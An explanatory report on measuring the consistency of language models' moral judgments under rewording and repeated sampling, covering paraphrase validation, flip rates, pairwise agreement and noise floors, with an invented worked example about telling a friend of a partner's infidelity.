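# Measuring the consistency of AI moral judgments under rewording and repeated sampling

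## What a moral consistency score measures

A moral consistency score measures how stable a language model's answers to a moral question are. Researchers ask the model the question many times, either in identical words or in several phrasings intended to mean the same thing. They reduce each response to a verdict, such as "yes", "wrong" or "no one at fault". The score gets worse as the verdicts vary more.

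People increasingly ask chatbots for advice about their own conflicts, so inconsistent verdicts have practical consequences. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models from 2024 and 2025 a set of 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the researchers had the posts retold from another point of view without changing the conflict, the verdict changed 24.3% of the time. Some of those changes would have happened anyway, because the way these models produce text means they can give different verdicts on an identical prompt.

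### From a prompt to a verdict

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in the textbook chapter *Large Language Models*. The model takes in the prompt and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure with the longer text. In the textbook's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and four candidate words have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The first word comes up most often, but the second still comes up about a third of the time.

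The temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness enters each choice. The software divides every logit by the temperature before it applies the softmax. If $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make the most probable token more likely. In the same example, its probability rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1. At a temperature of 10, the four words are almost equally likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most probable token approaches 1. Greedy decoding always chooses that token, so in principle an identical prompt produces identical text.

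Suppose a model must answer a moral question with either "yes" or "no", and the logit for "yes" is 1.4 higher than the logit for "no". The model answers "yes" about 80% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 94% of the time at 0.5, and always near zero, even though the logits are the same in all three cases. A user who asks once at a temperature of 1 has about a one-in-five chance of getting "no", and can't tell from that answer that the model usually says "yes".

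Most real answers run to more than one word, and many different texts express the same verdict. "Yes, tell her" and "I think your friend deserves to know" both come down to "yes". Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, deal with this by adding up the probabilities of all the texts that amount to the same choice. For a question $x$ and an action $a$, they define the action likelihood as

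$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c(a)} p(s \mid x)$$

where $c(a)$ is the set of all texts $s$ that express a preference for $a$. Nobody can list that set, since the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and several companies do not let outsiders see token probabilities at all. So Scherrer and colleagues estimate the sum by sampling. They send the same prompt repeatedly at a temperature of 1, convert each response into a verdict by a fixed rule, and take the share of responses that favor each action. If a model says "yes" in 8 of 10 responses, the estimate is 0.8.

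A single verdict is one draw from a probability distribution over verdicts. But much published work on the moral views of language models has used a single setup and treated the resulting verdict as a property of the model, a practice that van Nuenen and Sachdeva criticize.

### Asking again and asking in other words

Researchers can collect more draws by resampling, which means sending the identical prompt again, or by rewording, which means sending a paraphrase. Test designers in psychology and education faced a similar choice long before language models. Giving people the same test twice measures test-retest reliability, and giving them two versions built to the same specification measures parallel-forms reliability. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) applies both ideas to language models, using resampling for test-retest reliability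 and prompts of equivalent meaning for parallel-forms reliability. Testing a model also avoids a problem with retesting people, who may remember the first test while taking the second. A model that receives a prompt in a fresh conversation has no trace of its earlier answer.

Resampling and rewording can give very different results for the same model. Suppose one model answers "yes" half the time under every wording, while another always answers "yes" to half of the wordings and "no" to the rest. Both answer "yes" 50% of the time overall. Resampling makes the first look random and the second perfectly consistent, and only rewording reveals that the second model's answers vary too. Scherrer and colleagues found a similar contrast in a survey of 28 models. On questions with an obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, some models were uncertain because their choice depended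 on the wording, while others were uncertain whatever the wording.

Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define reliability broadly as the consistency of scores over replications of a measurement, and they say that no definition of a replication is correct for every purpose. The investigator has to choose one, which means deciding which kinds of variation should count, and then collect data that fit the choice. In their example, an investigator wants to know whether applicants to a degree program would keep their rank order with different questions on a different day. If the investigator computes a reliability coefficient from a single sitting, the data won't include the variation between days, and the coefficient will probably be too high.

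The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. A researcher who sends one wording twenty times learns how much chance affects the answers to that wording, but nothing about other wordings. Sending twenty wordings once each mixes variation due to chance with variation due to wording. Repeating every wording several times takes more queries, but it lets the researcher separate the two.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran every unaltered post three times per model and drew 15 samples for 200 of the posts. The models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of posts when the text stayed the same. This variation from sampling alone is the noise floor. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, flipped the verdict in 7.5% of cases. That rate is within the noise floor, so it is not by itself evidence that models react to trivial details. The rate for changes in point of view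 was 24.3%, well above the noise floor.

### Consistency and correctness

A model can get a high consistency score and still be wrong, because giving the same terrible advice every time counts as consistent. The term "true score" from test theory can obscure this. Lee and Harris explain that in the classical theory it means the average a test taker would get over endless replications, not some ideal value behind the test. A bias that pushes every result in the same direction can make a test less valid without making it less reliable. For a model answering a moral question, the true score would be the long-run share of "yes" answers over all the draws and wordings that the researcher counts as replications.

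Research on paraphrase consistency began with factual questions, where correctness is easy to check and can be compared with consistency. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, built on earlier consistency tests for question answering. They assembled 328 fill-in-the-blank sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, such as which network first aired a television series, and counted how often two patterns about the same fact produced the same answer. BERT-large, a well-known model of the time, was consistent on 61.1% of pairs and correct on 48.1% of facts. A baseline that ignored the details of the question and always gave the most common answer for that kind of fact was 100% consistent and 23.1% correct.

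Still, consistency and accuracy were related in that study. BERT-large was 65.2% consistent on facts that it got right under at least one phrasing and 48.1% consistent on facts that it never got right. A model seems to answer more consistently when it has learned the fact. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) later compared consistency with accuracy on two other benchmarks with known answers and found no direct relation, so the link may depend on the task or the scoring method.

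### Questions without an answer key

Consistency supplements accuracy when the question is factual. But many moral questions have no agreed right answers, so nobody can compute accuracy for them, and consistency is one of the few things left to measure.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) made the general case for testing consistency on tasks where people cannot judge a model's answer, either because the model is better than they are or because nobody knows the outcome yet. Each check relies on a rule that if several inputs are related in a certain way, the correct answers must also be related in a certain way. When a model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, but the check does not show which. Software engineers use the same idea and call it metamorphic testing.

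The method found faults even in very strong systems. Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any human, yet in some positions its estimate of the winning chances shifted by up to 69% when the researchers rotated or mirrored the board, which makes no difference to the game. In a test on bail decisions, GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more inclined to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes. Fluri and colleagues also note that one counterexample is enough to show that a model is inconsistent, but proving that it is consistent is infeasible for most properties.

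Delphi, a model trained on a huge collection of ethical judgments, proved inconsistent once the public could use it, according to Bonagiri and colleagues. Scherrer and colleagues then studied moral consistency statistically in 2023. Their survey used 687 scenarios with a clear answer and 680 without one, and presented each in six forms by combining three question templates with two orders of the possible actions. *SaGE* and its short companion paper, *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (2024), examine free-text answers instead. Both start from 10,000 moral questions, use a language model to paraphrase them, and score the answers with semantic graph entropy, which compares the principles behind the answers.

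Bonagiri and colleagues take up the argument of Fluri and colleagues, but it only partly applies to morality because it assumes that a right answer exists, even if it is unknown. That assumption is disputed in moral matters, where van Nuenen and Sachdeva call correctness "undefined". Someone who believes in moral facts can still infer that if a model replies both "tell her" and "don't tell her" to the same question, one reply is mistaken. A person who doubts them cannot infer this, but can object that two people with the same problem get opposite advice because of luck or because one of them tells the story better. This objection is about fairness and predictability, so it does not depend on there being a right answer. It also supports a weaker conclusion, since a model can treat everyone alike and advise them all badly.

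Both arguments depend on the prompts really asking the same question, which for paraphrases takes some checking.

### Principles and actions

A good score under rewording is little evidence of moral consistency in other senses, such as agreement between a model's general principles and its verdicts on particular cases. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports a systematic gap between the two, which Nunes and colleagues documented in 2024 with questionnaires from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of the basic kinds of moral concern. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this finding "moral hypocrisy". For example, a model that advised telling the friend every time would give consistent verdicts, but they would contradict its principles if it also endorsed the rule that outsiders should stay out of other people's relationships.

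A second meaning of consistency is that a model's actions match its moral judgments. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) defines a judgment-action gap, which researchers measure by asking a model what someone in a given situation ought to do, then placing the model in a matching situation as an agent and logging what it does. Here too, the model's judgments and actions can each be stable while contradicting each other. Resampling and rewording miss this contradiction because they only compare verdicts on the same question.

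### A small data set

An invented example makes the scores easier to compare. A model must say whether to tell a friend that their partner is unfaithful. The question has five wordings, A to E, and each wording has two option orders, ending with either "Answer yes or no" or "Answer no or yes". The model receives each of the ten resulting prompts five times and gives 50 verdicts in total.

| Wording | Question | "Yes" out of 5, yes first | "Yes" out of 5, no first | "Yes" out of 10 |
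|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | My friend's partner is cheating on them. Should I tell my friend? | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| B | I have found out that my friend's partner is unfaithful. Should I let my friend know? | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| C | Should I tell a friend that their partner is having an affair? | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| D | Should I be the one to tell my friend that their partner is unfaithful? | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| E | If I know that my friend's partner is cheating, ought I to tell my friend? | 5 | 4 | 9 |
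| All | | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 40 of 50 |

Testing only wording A would make the model look certain, while testing only wording D would suggest that it usually advises silence. The single "no" under each of B, C and E could easily be chance. The seven under D are less likely to be, though D may not ask quite the same question as the others. The counts in the table cannot settle whether the friend should be told the news.

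The order of the options also seems to matter, most of all under wording D. Until the section on separating sampling, wording and option order, the worked examples ignore option order and treat each wording as ten draws from a single distribution, with 10, 9, 9, 3 and 9 "yes" answers.

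## When two wordings ask the same moral question

A changed verdict is an inconsistency only if both wordings called for the same verdict. Scherrer and colleagues include this condition in their definition of a question form, a function $z$ that changes the syntax of a question $x$ while keeping $z(x)$ semantically equivalent to $x$. Equivalence is usually easy to judge for arithmetic questions, but a small change in the phrasing of a moral question can introduce a new reason, assign blame or set a different standard, so it helps to check equivalence at three levels.

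### Same facts, same considerations, same question

Two wordings state the same facts if they describe the same people, actions, outcomes and state of knowledge. "My friend's partner is cheating" and "I suspect that my friend's partner is cheating" differ in what the speaker knows, so a sensible adviser might recommend speaking up in the first case and waiting in the second.

Two wordings share the same morally relevant considerations if they give the reader the same reasons for and against the act. They ask the same question if they call for the same kind of judgment about the same act, compared with the same alternatives. "Should I tell my friend?", "May I tell my friend?" and "Would I be a bad person if I kept quiet?" are three different questions, even when they follow an identical story.

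Considerations are the hardest of these to check, because two texts can describe the same events and still emphasize different things. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, made small additions to 302 dilemmas from the survey by Scherrer and colleagues, keeping the available actions and core outcomes fixed. Some additions spelled out a benefit of breaking a moral rule, such as preventing a greater loss of life. Others described the victims' suffering vividly or turned strangers into family members. Nearly all of the 22 models tested became more likely to choose breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

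People's judgments moved in the same direction in a survey of 132 participants on 20 of the scenarios. Support for breaking the rule rose by 12.2 points when family was involved, 10.5 points when suffering was described vividly, and 8.3 points when a benefit was stated. Turning a stranger into a relative arguably changes the facts, but mentioning screams or an obvious benefit adds little that a careful reader couldn't have inferred. A paraphrasing tool that makes a text more vivid can therefore shift verdicts without changing the events described.

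### Hard cases

In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, a thesis on consistency in language models, Bonagiri (2025) describes "Should you tell your friend about their partner's infidelity?" and "Is it right to inform a friend that their romantic partner is cheating?" as semantically identical. Both questions concern the same problem as this report's invented data set. Their facts match, but they may not ask the same thing, because an act can be right, in the sense of permissible, without being something a person ought to do. For example, giving a stranger your umbrella is right in this sense, but so is keeping it.

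If "right" means "permissible", a model that answers "no, you needn't" to the first question and "yes, that would be fine" to the second is consistent. Answering that one should tell but that it would be wrong to do so is a contradiction. "Right" can also mean "the right thing to do", which makes the two questions equivalent. Researchers who use this pair have to decide which meaning to apply, or replace "is it right to" with "ought one to".

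Whether "kill" can replace "let die" without changing the moral question depends on a disputed moral theory. Suppose one wording asks whether a doctor should switch off a ventilator and let the patient die, and another asks whether the doctor should kill the patient by switching off the ventilator. The physical events are the same, so people who judge acts only by their outcomes will see one question and call a model inconsistent if its verdict changes. Many others think killing is worse than allowing a death, so for them the second wording already classifies the act as the worse kind. Checking what the wordings mean cannot settle this disagreement. The safest course is to leave such pairs out of a general consistency score or report them separately.

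Loaded verbs also change the moral question, but less visibly. "Tell", "expose" and "snitch on" can all describe the same conversation, but "snitch on" implies that it was wrong. Other verbs imply intent. "I excluded my sister" describes a deliberate choice, whereas "I didn't invite my sister" could describe an oversight. A language model asked to vary the wording will readily swap neutral and loaded verbs, since a thesaurus lists them as near-synonyms.

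A narrator's tone can be evidence as well. In one post used by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, the narrator had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. His actions were the same in both versions, but a friend hearing the second might reasonably conclude that he had not listened to her. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat edits like this as additions to the dilemma, and accept that they may reasonably change the verdict.

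Even deleting a sentence that looks like background can change the moral question. One edit that was meant to be superficial removed the narrator's age, height and weight from a post about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. If those details affect how fair a remark about someone's body was, the models had a reason to change it.

The rewrites that changed the point of view also changed the question. The original posts ask "Am I the asshole?", while the instructions for the first-person rewrite called for an ending such as "Am I at fault?", and the answer labels changed to match. Someone who forgets a birthday is at fault without being an asshole, so some of the verdict changes may come from the new standard rather than the new viewpoint.

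In the invented data set, wordings A, B, C and E all contrast telling the friend with keeping quiet. Wording D, "Should I be the one to tell my friend", contrasts the narrator with other people who could break the news, such as the unfaithful partner. Its three "yes" answers out of ten may reflect a judgment that the partner should confess first. D involves the same infidelity, but the question is different, and the relevant considerations probably are too.

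### How researchers make paraphrases

Writing paraphrases by hand gives the most control, but it is slow, and a few writers tend to produce only a few styles. Templates reduce the work because each one can be reused for many questions. Scherrer and colleagues' templates change how the model has to state its choice but keep the description of the scenario, so the facts and considerations stay almost completely the same. For the same reason, they provide little evidence of how the model would react if a user told the story differently.

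Back-translation rewords a question by translating it into another language and back. It produces natural variety but can lose distinctions that matter in ethics. The French verb "devoir" covers both "should" and "must", so "Should I tell my friend?" may come back as "Must I tell my friend?", which asks about a stronger obligation.

Most recent studies use a language model to reword the questions. Bonagiri and colleagues used Vicuna-13b, an open model from 2023, which they chose after looking through its paraphrases and finding them suitable. Their prompt contained one example and told the model to be concise and keep the meaning the same. They asked for five paraphrases of each question and kept those that passed an automatic quality filter.

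Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Gemini 2.5 Flash at a temperature of 0.4 to make the edits, with a separate prompt for each kind. The prompt for changing a trivial detail allowed exactly one change, such as the weather or the time of day, and ruled out any change to relationships, intentions or outcomes. Narrow instructions make the result easier to check, because a reviewer knows which changes are allowed. The point-of-view prompts had to give the model more freedom because they required rewriting the whole post.

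Instructions can also prevent known errors. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used a model to paraphrase 53,966 benchmark questions five times each, with instructions to preserve the meaning and avoid negations. The model refused only 31 of them, typically because of explicit language or sensitive content. Refusals could matter more in a moral data set, where questions about suicide or violence are common and often among the hardest.

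### How researchers check them

The simplest automatic check is embedding similarity. A model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the software measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The score is good at detecting a change of topic but much worse at detecting a change of logic, because adding "not" leaves most of a sentence unchanged. Swapping roles causes the same problem. "Should I tell my friend what her partner did?" and "Should I tell her partner what my friend did?" contain the same nine words, so a score that only counts shared words can't distinguish them. Embeddings reflect word order, but the two questions have so much in common that they can still get a high similarity score.

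Copies are a weakness of similarity scores too, since the most similar paraphrase of all is the original sentence. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation*, designed ParaScore to fix this. It rewards a candidate for staying close in meaning and penalizes it for staying too close in wording. The version that needs no human-written reference is

$$\text{ParaScore}(x,c) = \text{Sim}(x,c) + \omega \cdot DS(d)$$

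Here $x$ is the original, $c$ is the candidate and Sim is BERTScore, a similarity measure that compares the embeddings of individual tokens. The weight $\omega$ is a setting that the user chooses. The distance $d$ is the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. The divergence term is

$$DS(d) = \begin{cases} \gamma & \text{if } d > \gamma \\ d \cdot \dfrac{\gamma+1}{\gamma} - 1 & \text{if } 0 \le d \le \gamma \end{cases}$$

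with $\gamma$ fixed at 0.35. An exact copy has a distance of 0 and a divergence term of −1. The term climbs in a straight line to 0.35 as the distance reaches 0.35, and then stays there. Shen and colleagues chose this shape because human ratings of paraphrases rose with distance up to about that point and had almost no relation to it afterwards.

Bonagiri and colleagues kept paraphrases with a ParaScore above 0.8, but how strict that threshold is depends on $\omega$, the weight given to differences in wording. An exact copy has a similarity of 1 and a ParaScore of $1 - \omega$, so it passes whenever $\omega$ is below 0.2. A candidate with very different wording passes if its similarity exceeds $0.8 - 0.35\omega$. Neither the similarity term nor the wording term measures whether "should" has become "may" or whether a neutral verb has become an accusing one.

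Without a reference, ParaScore correlated moderately with human ratings, at 0.49 on English tweets and 0.40 on a set of Chinese sentences, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Plain BERTScore did just as well on both. ParaScore did better only after Shen and colleagues added copies of the original sentences to the candidates, which lowered BERTScore's correlation on the tweets from 0.49 to 0.32, while ParaScore's was 0.50. Its advantage is therefore in detecting copies. The human raters judged general paraphrase quality, not moral equivalence.

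Entailment is a stricter test. A model trained for natural language inference decides whether one statement follows from another, and two statements count as equivalent if each follows from the other. Questions are neither true nor false, so the researcher has to turn them into statements. Bonagiri's pair becomes "You should tell your friend" and "It is right to tell your friend". If "right" means permissible, the first statement entails the second but not the reverse, so the pair does not count as equivalent. Two-way entailment can therefore, in principle, detect a difference that similarity scores miss. However, the result depends on how well the inference model handles moral vocabulary, and the test may miss differences of tone that no statement captures.

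Human audits can cover all three levels if reviewers check for them. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, two raters each checked the same 100 rewritten dilemmas against five yes-or-no criteria. Both found that every item kept the core conflict, and 94% of items passed every check, according to the paper. These results suggest that gross errors are uncommon, but finding no lost conflicts in 100 random items is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

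In the more detailed ratings, one rater noted unintended changes in 19 items and the other in 8. They gave the same answer on 75 items, which means that 26 items were flagged by at least one rater but only one was flagged by both. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the disagreements as minor, such as shifts in tone or awkwardly placed sentences. But tone can change a moral verdict, and they acknowledge in their limitations that rewrites meant to preserve content can subtly alter agency, intent or social distance.

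### How often machine paraphrases go wrong

Published failure rates for paraphrases vary widely, mostly because researchers define failure differently. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 paraphrase short texts from a test of gender stereotypes by making one specified kind of change, such as replacing words with synonyms or turning active sentences into passive ones. People checked 4,452 paraphrases and counted one as valid only if it followed the instruction, kept the meaning and sounded natural. About 62% of DeepSeek's synonym swaps were valid. For changes between active and passive, roughly 33% of GPT-4o's paraphrases and 39% of DeepSeek's were valid.

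The reviewers often rejected paraphrases for faults other than a change in meaning. The most common fault in the synonym swaps was unnatural phrasing, and in the changes between active and passive voice it was failure to follow the instruction. The reviewers also found synonyms hard to judge. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only about 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which suggests that people have no settled sense of when a near-synonym is close enough in meaning.

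At the other extreme, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports human agreement above 92% on each of four data sets, and at least 95% on three of them, in a check of about 1,250 pairs. Its questions concerned mathematics and facts, and its paraphrases had already passed an automatic filter. Chataigner and colleagues counted every candidate, including those a filter would have removed.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports both an automatic score and human ratings for the same reworded prompts. Claude 3 Opus reworded prompts that ask a language model to grade texts, and the average embedding similarity was 0.93, well above the common cutoff of 0.80. Three people then rated whether each pair of prompts called for the same task, and their average rating was 76 out of 100. The two scales are not interchangeable, and the paper counts 76 as high. But the raters agreed well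 with one another, so the 24-point shortfall is probably not just noise, and prompts with an average similarity of 0.93 can evidently still differ in ways that people notice.

Language models can be too lenient when they check paraphrases. *SPARTA* (2025), a study of models that pick out objects in images from indirect descriptions, found that language-model checkers often accepted paraphrases that had become very long or abstract, some of them close to riddles. The study then improved the instructions and accepted only paraphrases with a score of 5. It also argues that "the same meaning" is too broad a definition for automatic checking. This should apply even more to moral questions, because two wordings can match at one of the three levels and differ at another.

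None of these studies measured how often paraphrasing a moral question changes the verdict it deserves. The closest evidence is van Nuenen and Sachdeva's audit of 100 items.

### How faulty paraphrases distort the score

Even a small share of faulty paraphrases puts a limit on the best possible score. Suppose that 6% of paraphrases change the meaning of the question, and that half of those deserve a different verdict. A perfect judge, who always gives the deserved verdict, will then change its verdict on

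$$0.06 \times 0.5 = 0.03$$

or 3% of paraphrases. A model with a flip rate of 3% on this test could be flawless, and a model with a flip rate of 0% would be ignoring differences that matter.

The 3% applies when the researcher compares each paraphrase with the original. If the researcher compares two paraphrases with each other, either could be faulty. With only two possible verdicts, the perfect judge's rate then rises to $2 \times 0.03 \times 0.97$, or 5.8%. The rate also grows with the number of paraphrases if a question counts as inconsistent whenever any paraphrase gets a different verdict from the original. With five independent paraphrases, the perfect judge is counted as inconsistent on $1 - 0.97^5$, or about 14% of questions.

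Searching for the worst wording makes this problem much larger. In the same example, a researcher who tries 20 paraphrases of each question and keeps the most damaging one would find a changed verdict on about 46% of questions, even for the perfect judge. Changing a question's meaning is one of the easiest ways to change the answer, so an adversarial search tends to select the paraphrases that the filter wrongly let through. The resulting score can be a useful warning of what a determined user could bring about, but it does not estimate ordinary consistency, and a person needs to check each wording the search finds.

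Strict filters have the opposite effect, making a model look more consistent than it is. The paraphrases most certain to keep the meaning are those that barely differ from the original, and a model is likely to treat them alike. Chataigner and colleagues even kept the original sentence whenever no paraphrase passed their filter. Suppose a model changes its verdict on 10% of real paraphrases, and 40% of the test items are unaltered originals. Ignoring random variation between samples, the reported flip rate would be 6%. A researcher can guard against this by reporting how much the surviving paraphrases differ from the originals and how many questions kept no real paraphrase.

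Strict filters can also be inaccurate. Chataigner and colleagues' automatic filter accepted some changes between active and passive voice, but human reviewers considered only 43% of them valid.

One remedy is to vary how strictly paraphrases are filtered and compare the results. *Same Question, Different Answers* repeated its analysis using only paraphrases that several language models all accepted as equivalent. The inconsistency remained, so faulty paraphrases are unlikely to explain most of it. If a moral consistency score improved sharply under the same filter, the researcher would have to find out whether the filter had removed faulty paraphrases or merely difficult ones.

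The choice of generator also matters because a model may respond differently to text in its own style. For this reason, van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not test Gemini, their generator, and Chataigner and colleagues excluded both of theirs. It is easier to overlook a generator that is only related to a tested model. Bonagiri and colleagues used a version of Vicuna fine-tuned from Llama 2, and two of the eleven models they compared were Llama 2 chat models. It is unclear whether this helped or hurt those models, but a second generator from another family would show how much it matters.

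### Choosing a distribution over wordings

Even a perfect set of paraphrases leaves one decision open, which is how much each wording should count. Scherrer and colleagues make this explicit. If $p(z)$ is the weight given to question form $z$, the overall probability that the model chooses action $a$ is

$$p(a \mid \mathcal{Z}(x)) = \sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} p(a \mid z(x))\, p(z)$$

where $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of question forms. They point out that a natural choice of $p(z)$ would require a model of how typical users phrase their questions, which is hard to come by. The analyst therefore has to choose, and different choices can lead to different conclusions. Scherrer and colleagues gave all their forms equal weight.

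The invented data set shows how much can depend on this. The model's answers are the same in every row below, and only the weights change.

| Weights on the wordings | Overall share of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Equal weights on A to E | 80% |
| Equal weights on A, B, C and E, with D left out | 92.5% |
| 60% on A, 10% on each of the others | 90% |
| 60% on D, 10% on each of the others | 55% |
| Equal weights after adding three near-copies of A that always get "yes" | 87.5% |

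Leaving out D is justified if it asks a different question, but researchers should decide that before seeing the answers, because dropping it afterward amounts to choosing the result. The last row shows that equal weights give more influence to whatever phrasing the generator happens to repeat, so they are not neutral.

Language models tend to repeat the same few kinds of paraphrase. When Chataigner and colleagues asked for paraphrases without specifying a type, their classifier labeled most of the results as formal rewrites or synonym swaps, though it made many errors. Such a set represents careful writers better than people who type the way they talk. Filtering the paraphrases can add to the imbalance. One of the study's checks used a language model to detect unnatural sentences, and it worked badly on African American English, possibly because the model was biased against the dialect.

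Averaging over wordings can also hide effects that cancel out. In one test, which measured accuracy rather than moral verdicts, Llama-3-8B's score fell by only 0.12% across all the controlled paraphrases, but it rose by 1.92% with formal wording and fell by 1.6% with synonyms. A moral consistency score could hide a similar split, with one group of users hearing "yes" more often than another because of how they write.

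How much weight each wording should get depends on what the score is for. A company that wants to know how often its customers get conflicting advice needs to weight wordings roughly by how often customers use them. A researcher comparing ten models can weight wordings equally, as long as every model gets the same list. Someone looking for unfair treatment should score each style of writing separately before averaging.

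## Flip rates and pairwise agreement

The simplest consistency score counts changed verdicts. A researcher picks a reference verdict for a question, collects more verdicts on the same question and reports the share that differ from the reference. If $v_0$ is the reference and $v_1, \dots, v_K$ are the other verdicts, the flip rate is

$$F = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[v_k \neq v_0]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they match. Pairwise agreement needs no reference. It is the share of matching pairs when every verdict is compared with every other:

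$$A = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} \mathbb{1}[v_i = v_j]$$

### Both scores on the invented data

The model's most common verdict is "yes" under wordings A, B, C and E and "no" under D. The flip rate is 25% with A as the reference, because one of the other four wordings produces a different verdict. The five wordings form ten pairs, and the verdicts match in the six pairs that don't include D, so the pairwise agreement is 0.60.

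A user, however, sees one answer rather than the most common of ten. If $p_i$ is the share of "yes" answers under wording $i$, one answer sampled under wording $i$ matches one sampled under wording $j$ with probability $p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$. This probability is 0.90 for A and B, 0.82 for B and C, and 0.34 for B and D. The average over all ten pairs is 0.648.

Two draws under the same wording match more often than two draws under different wordings, because only chance separates them. The ten draws under each wording form 45 pairs. All 45 match under A, 36 under each of B, C and E, and 24 under D. The average agreement is therefore 0.787 within a wording, compared with 0.648 across wordings.

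The figure for most common verdicts, 0.60, is the lowest of the three because taking the most common verdict counts every wording as "always yes" or "always no". Discarding the occasional "no" under B, C and E raises agreement, but discarding D's three "yes" answers lowers it by more here.

The choice of reference can matter more still.

| Reference wording | Flip rate, most common verdicts | Flip rate, single draws |
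|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 25% |
| B, C or E | 25% | 28% |
| D | 100% | 67% |
| Average over all five | 40% | 35.2% |

The averages in the last row are one minus the pairwise agreements of 0.60 and 0.648. Pairwise agreement uses each wording as the reference in turn, so it suits paraphrases with equal standing. A fixed reference makes more sense when one text has special status, such as a user's original post.

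Scores that use the most common verdict also depend on a threshold. Sauter and Schirmer count a flip when the probability of breaking the moral rule, estimated from 60 responses, crosses 0.5, so a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts but a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 doesn't. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), a study of how models allocate medical care between two people, found a large shift that produced few flips. Information about caregiving caused the largest probability shift of any model in the study in DeepSeek V4 Flash, but its flip rate was only 0.19, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5-mini. In some cases, DeepSeek's probability started so far below 0.5 that even a large shift didn't bring it above the threshold.

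### The noise floor

Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability $p$ and a researcher sends it the identical prompt twice. The verdicts differ if the first is "yes" and the second "no", which has probability $p(1-p)$, or the other way round, which has the same probability. The chance of a disagreement is

$$2p(1-p)$$

If a model says "yes" with probability $p = 0.9$, it will seem to flip in 18% of comparisons between two runs, even when the prompt is unchanged. The rate is highest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 50%. If each run is compared with the model's usual verdict instead of with another run, the rate at $p = 0.9$ is only 10%.

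Half of the flips between two single runs occur because the reference was the unusual answer and the new verdict is the usual one. Huang and Zhang (2026) encountered a version of this problem in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, which studied how 11 models respond to a user who pushes back. They replayed a moral question, an answer and a line of pushback, then compared the result with a control without the pushback. When the replayed answer was one that the model seldom gave, a mildly worded opposing opinion raised the flip rate by 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points in nine of ten models. The models switched almost regardless of the pushback's content, so they were mostly returning to their usual verdict rather than deferring to the user. The formula assumes a fresh conversation, and it predicted far too many flips in the control, where models could see their earlier answer.

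For two wordings, the chance that single draws disagree has a useful form:

$$p_i(1-p_j) + p_j(1-p_i) = p_i(1-p_i) + p_j(1-p_j) + (p_i - p_j)^2$$

The first two terms on the right are the average of the two wordings' noise floors. The effect of wording is the squared difference, which is small for moderate shifts. If a new wording lowers the share of "yes" from 90% to 80%, disagreement rises one percentage point above the average floor, while a drop from 90% to 30% adds 36 points. In the invented data, verdicts disagree 35.2% of the time across wordings and 21.3% of the time within one. Wording therefore adds 13.9 points, nearly all because of D.

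*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) applies the same subtraction to 25 models that grade other models' texts. The tasks are not moral ones, but the results show how noise can hide sensitivity to wording. When rating the coherence of summaries, Llama 3 8B always agreed with itself on an identical prompt and agreed 66.8% of the time across two wordings. DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with itself 67.0% of the time on an identical prompt and 61.6% across two wordings. The two models' agreement across wordings is similar, but rewording lowered Llama's by 33 points and DeepSeek's by only 5. DeepSeek isn't necessarily less sensitive to wording, because a model that often contradicts itself on an identical prompt has less agreement to lose. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret the difference when agreement on the identical prompt is below 0.90. The invented model's agreement,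 0.787, is below that threshold.

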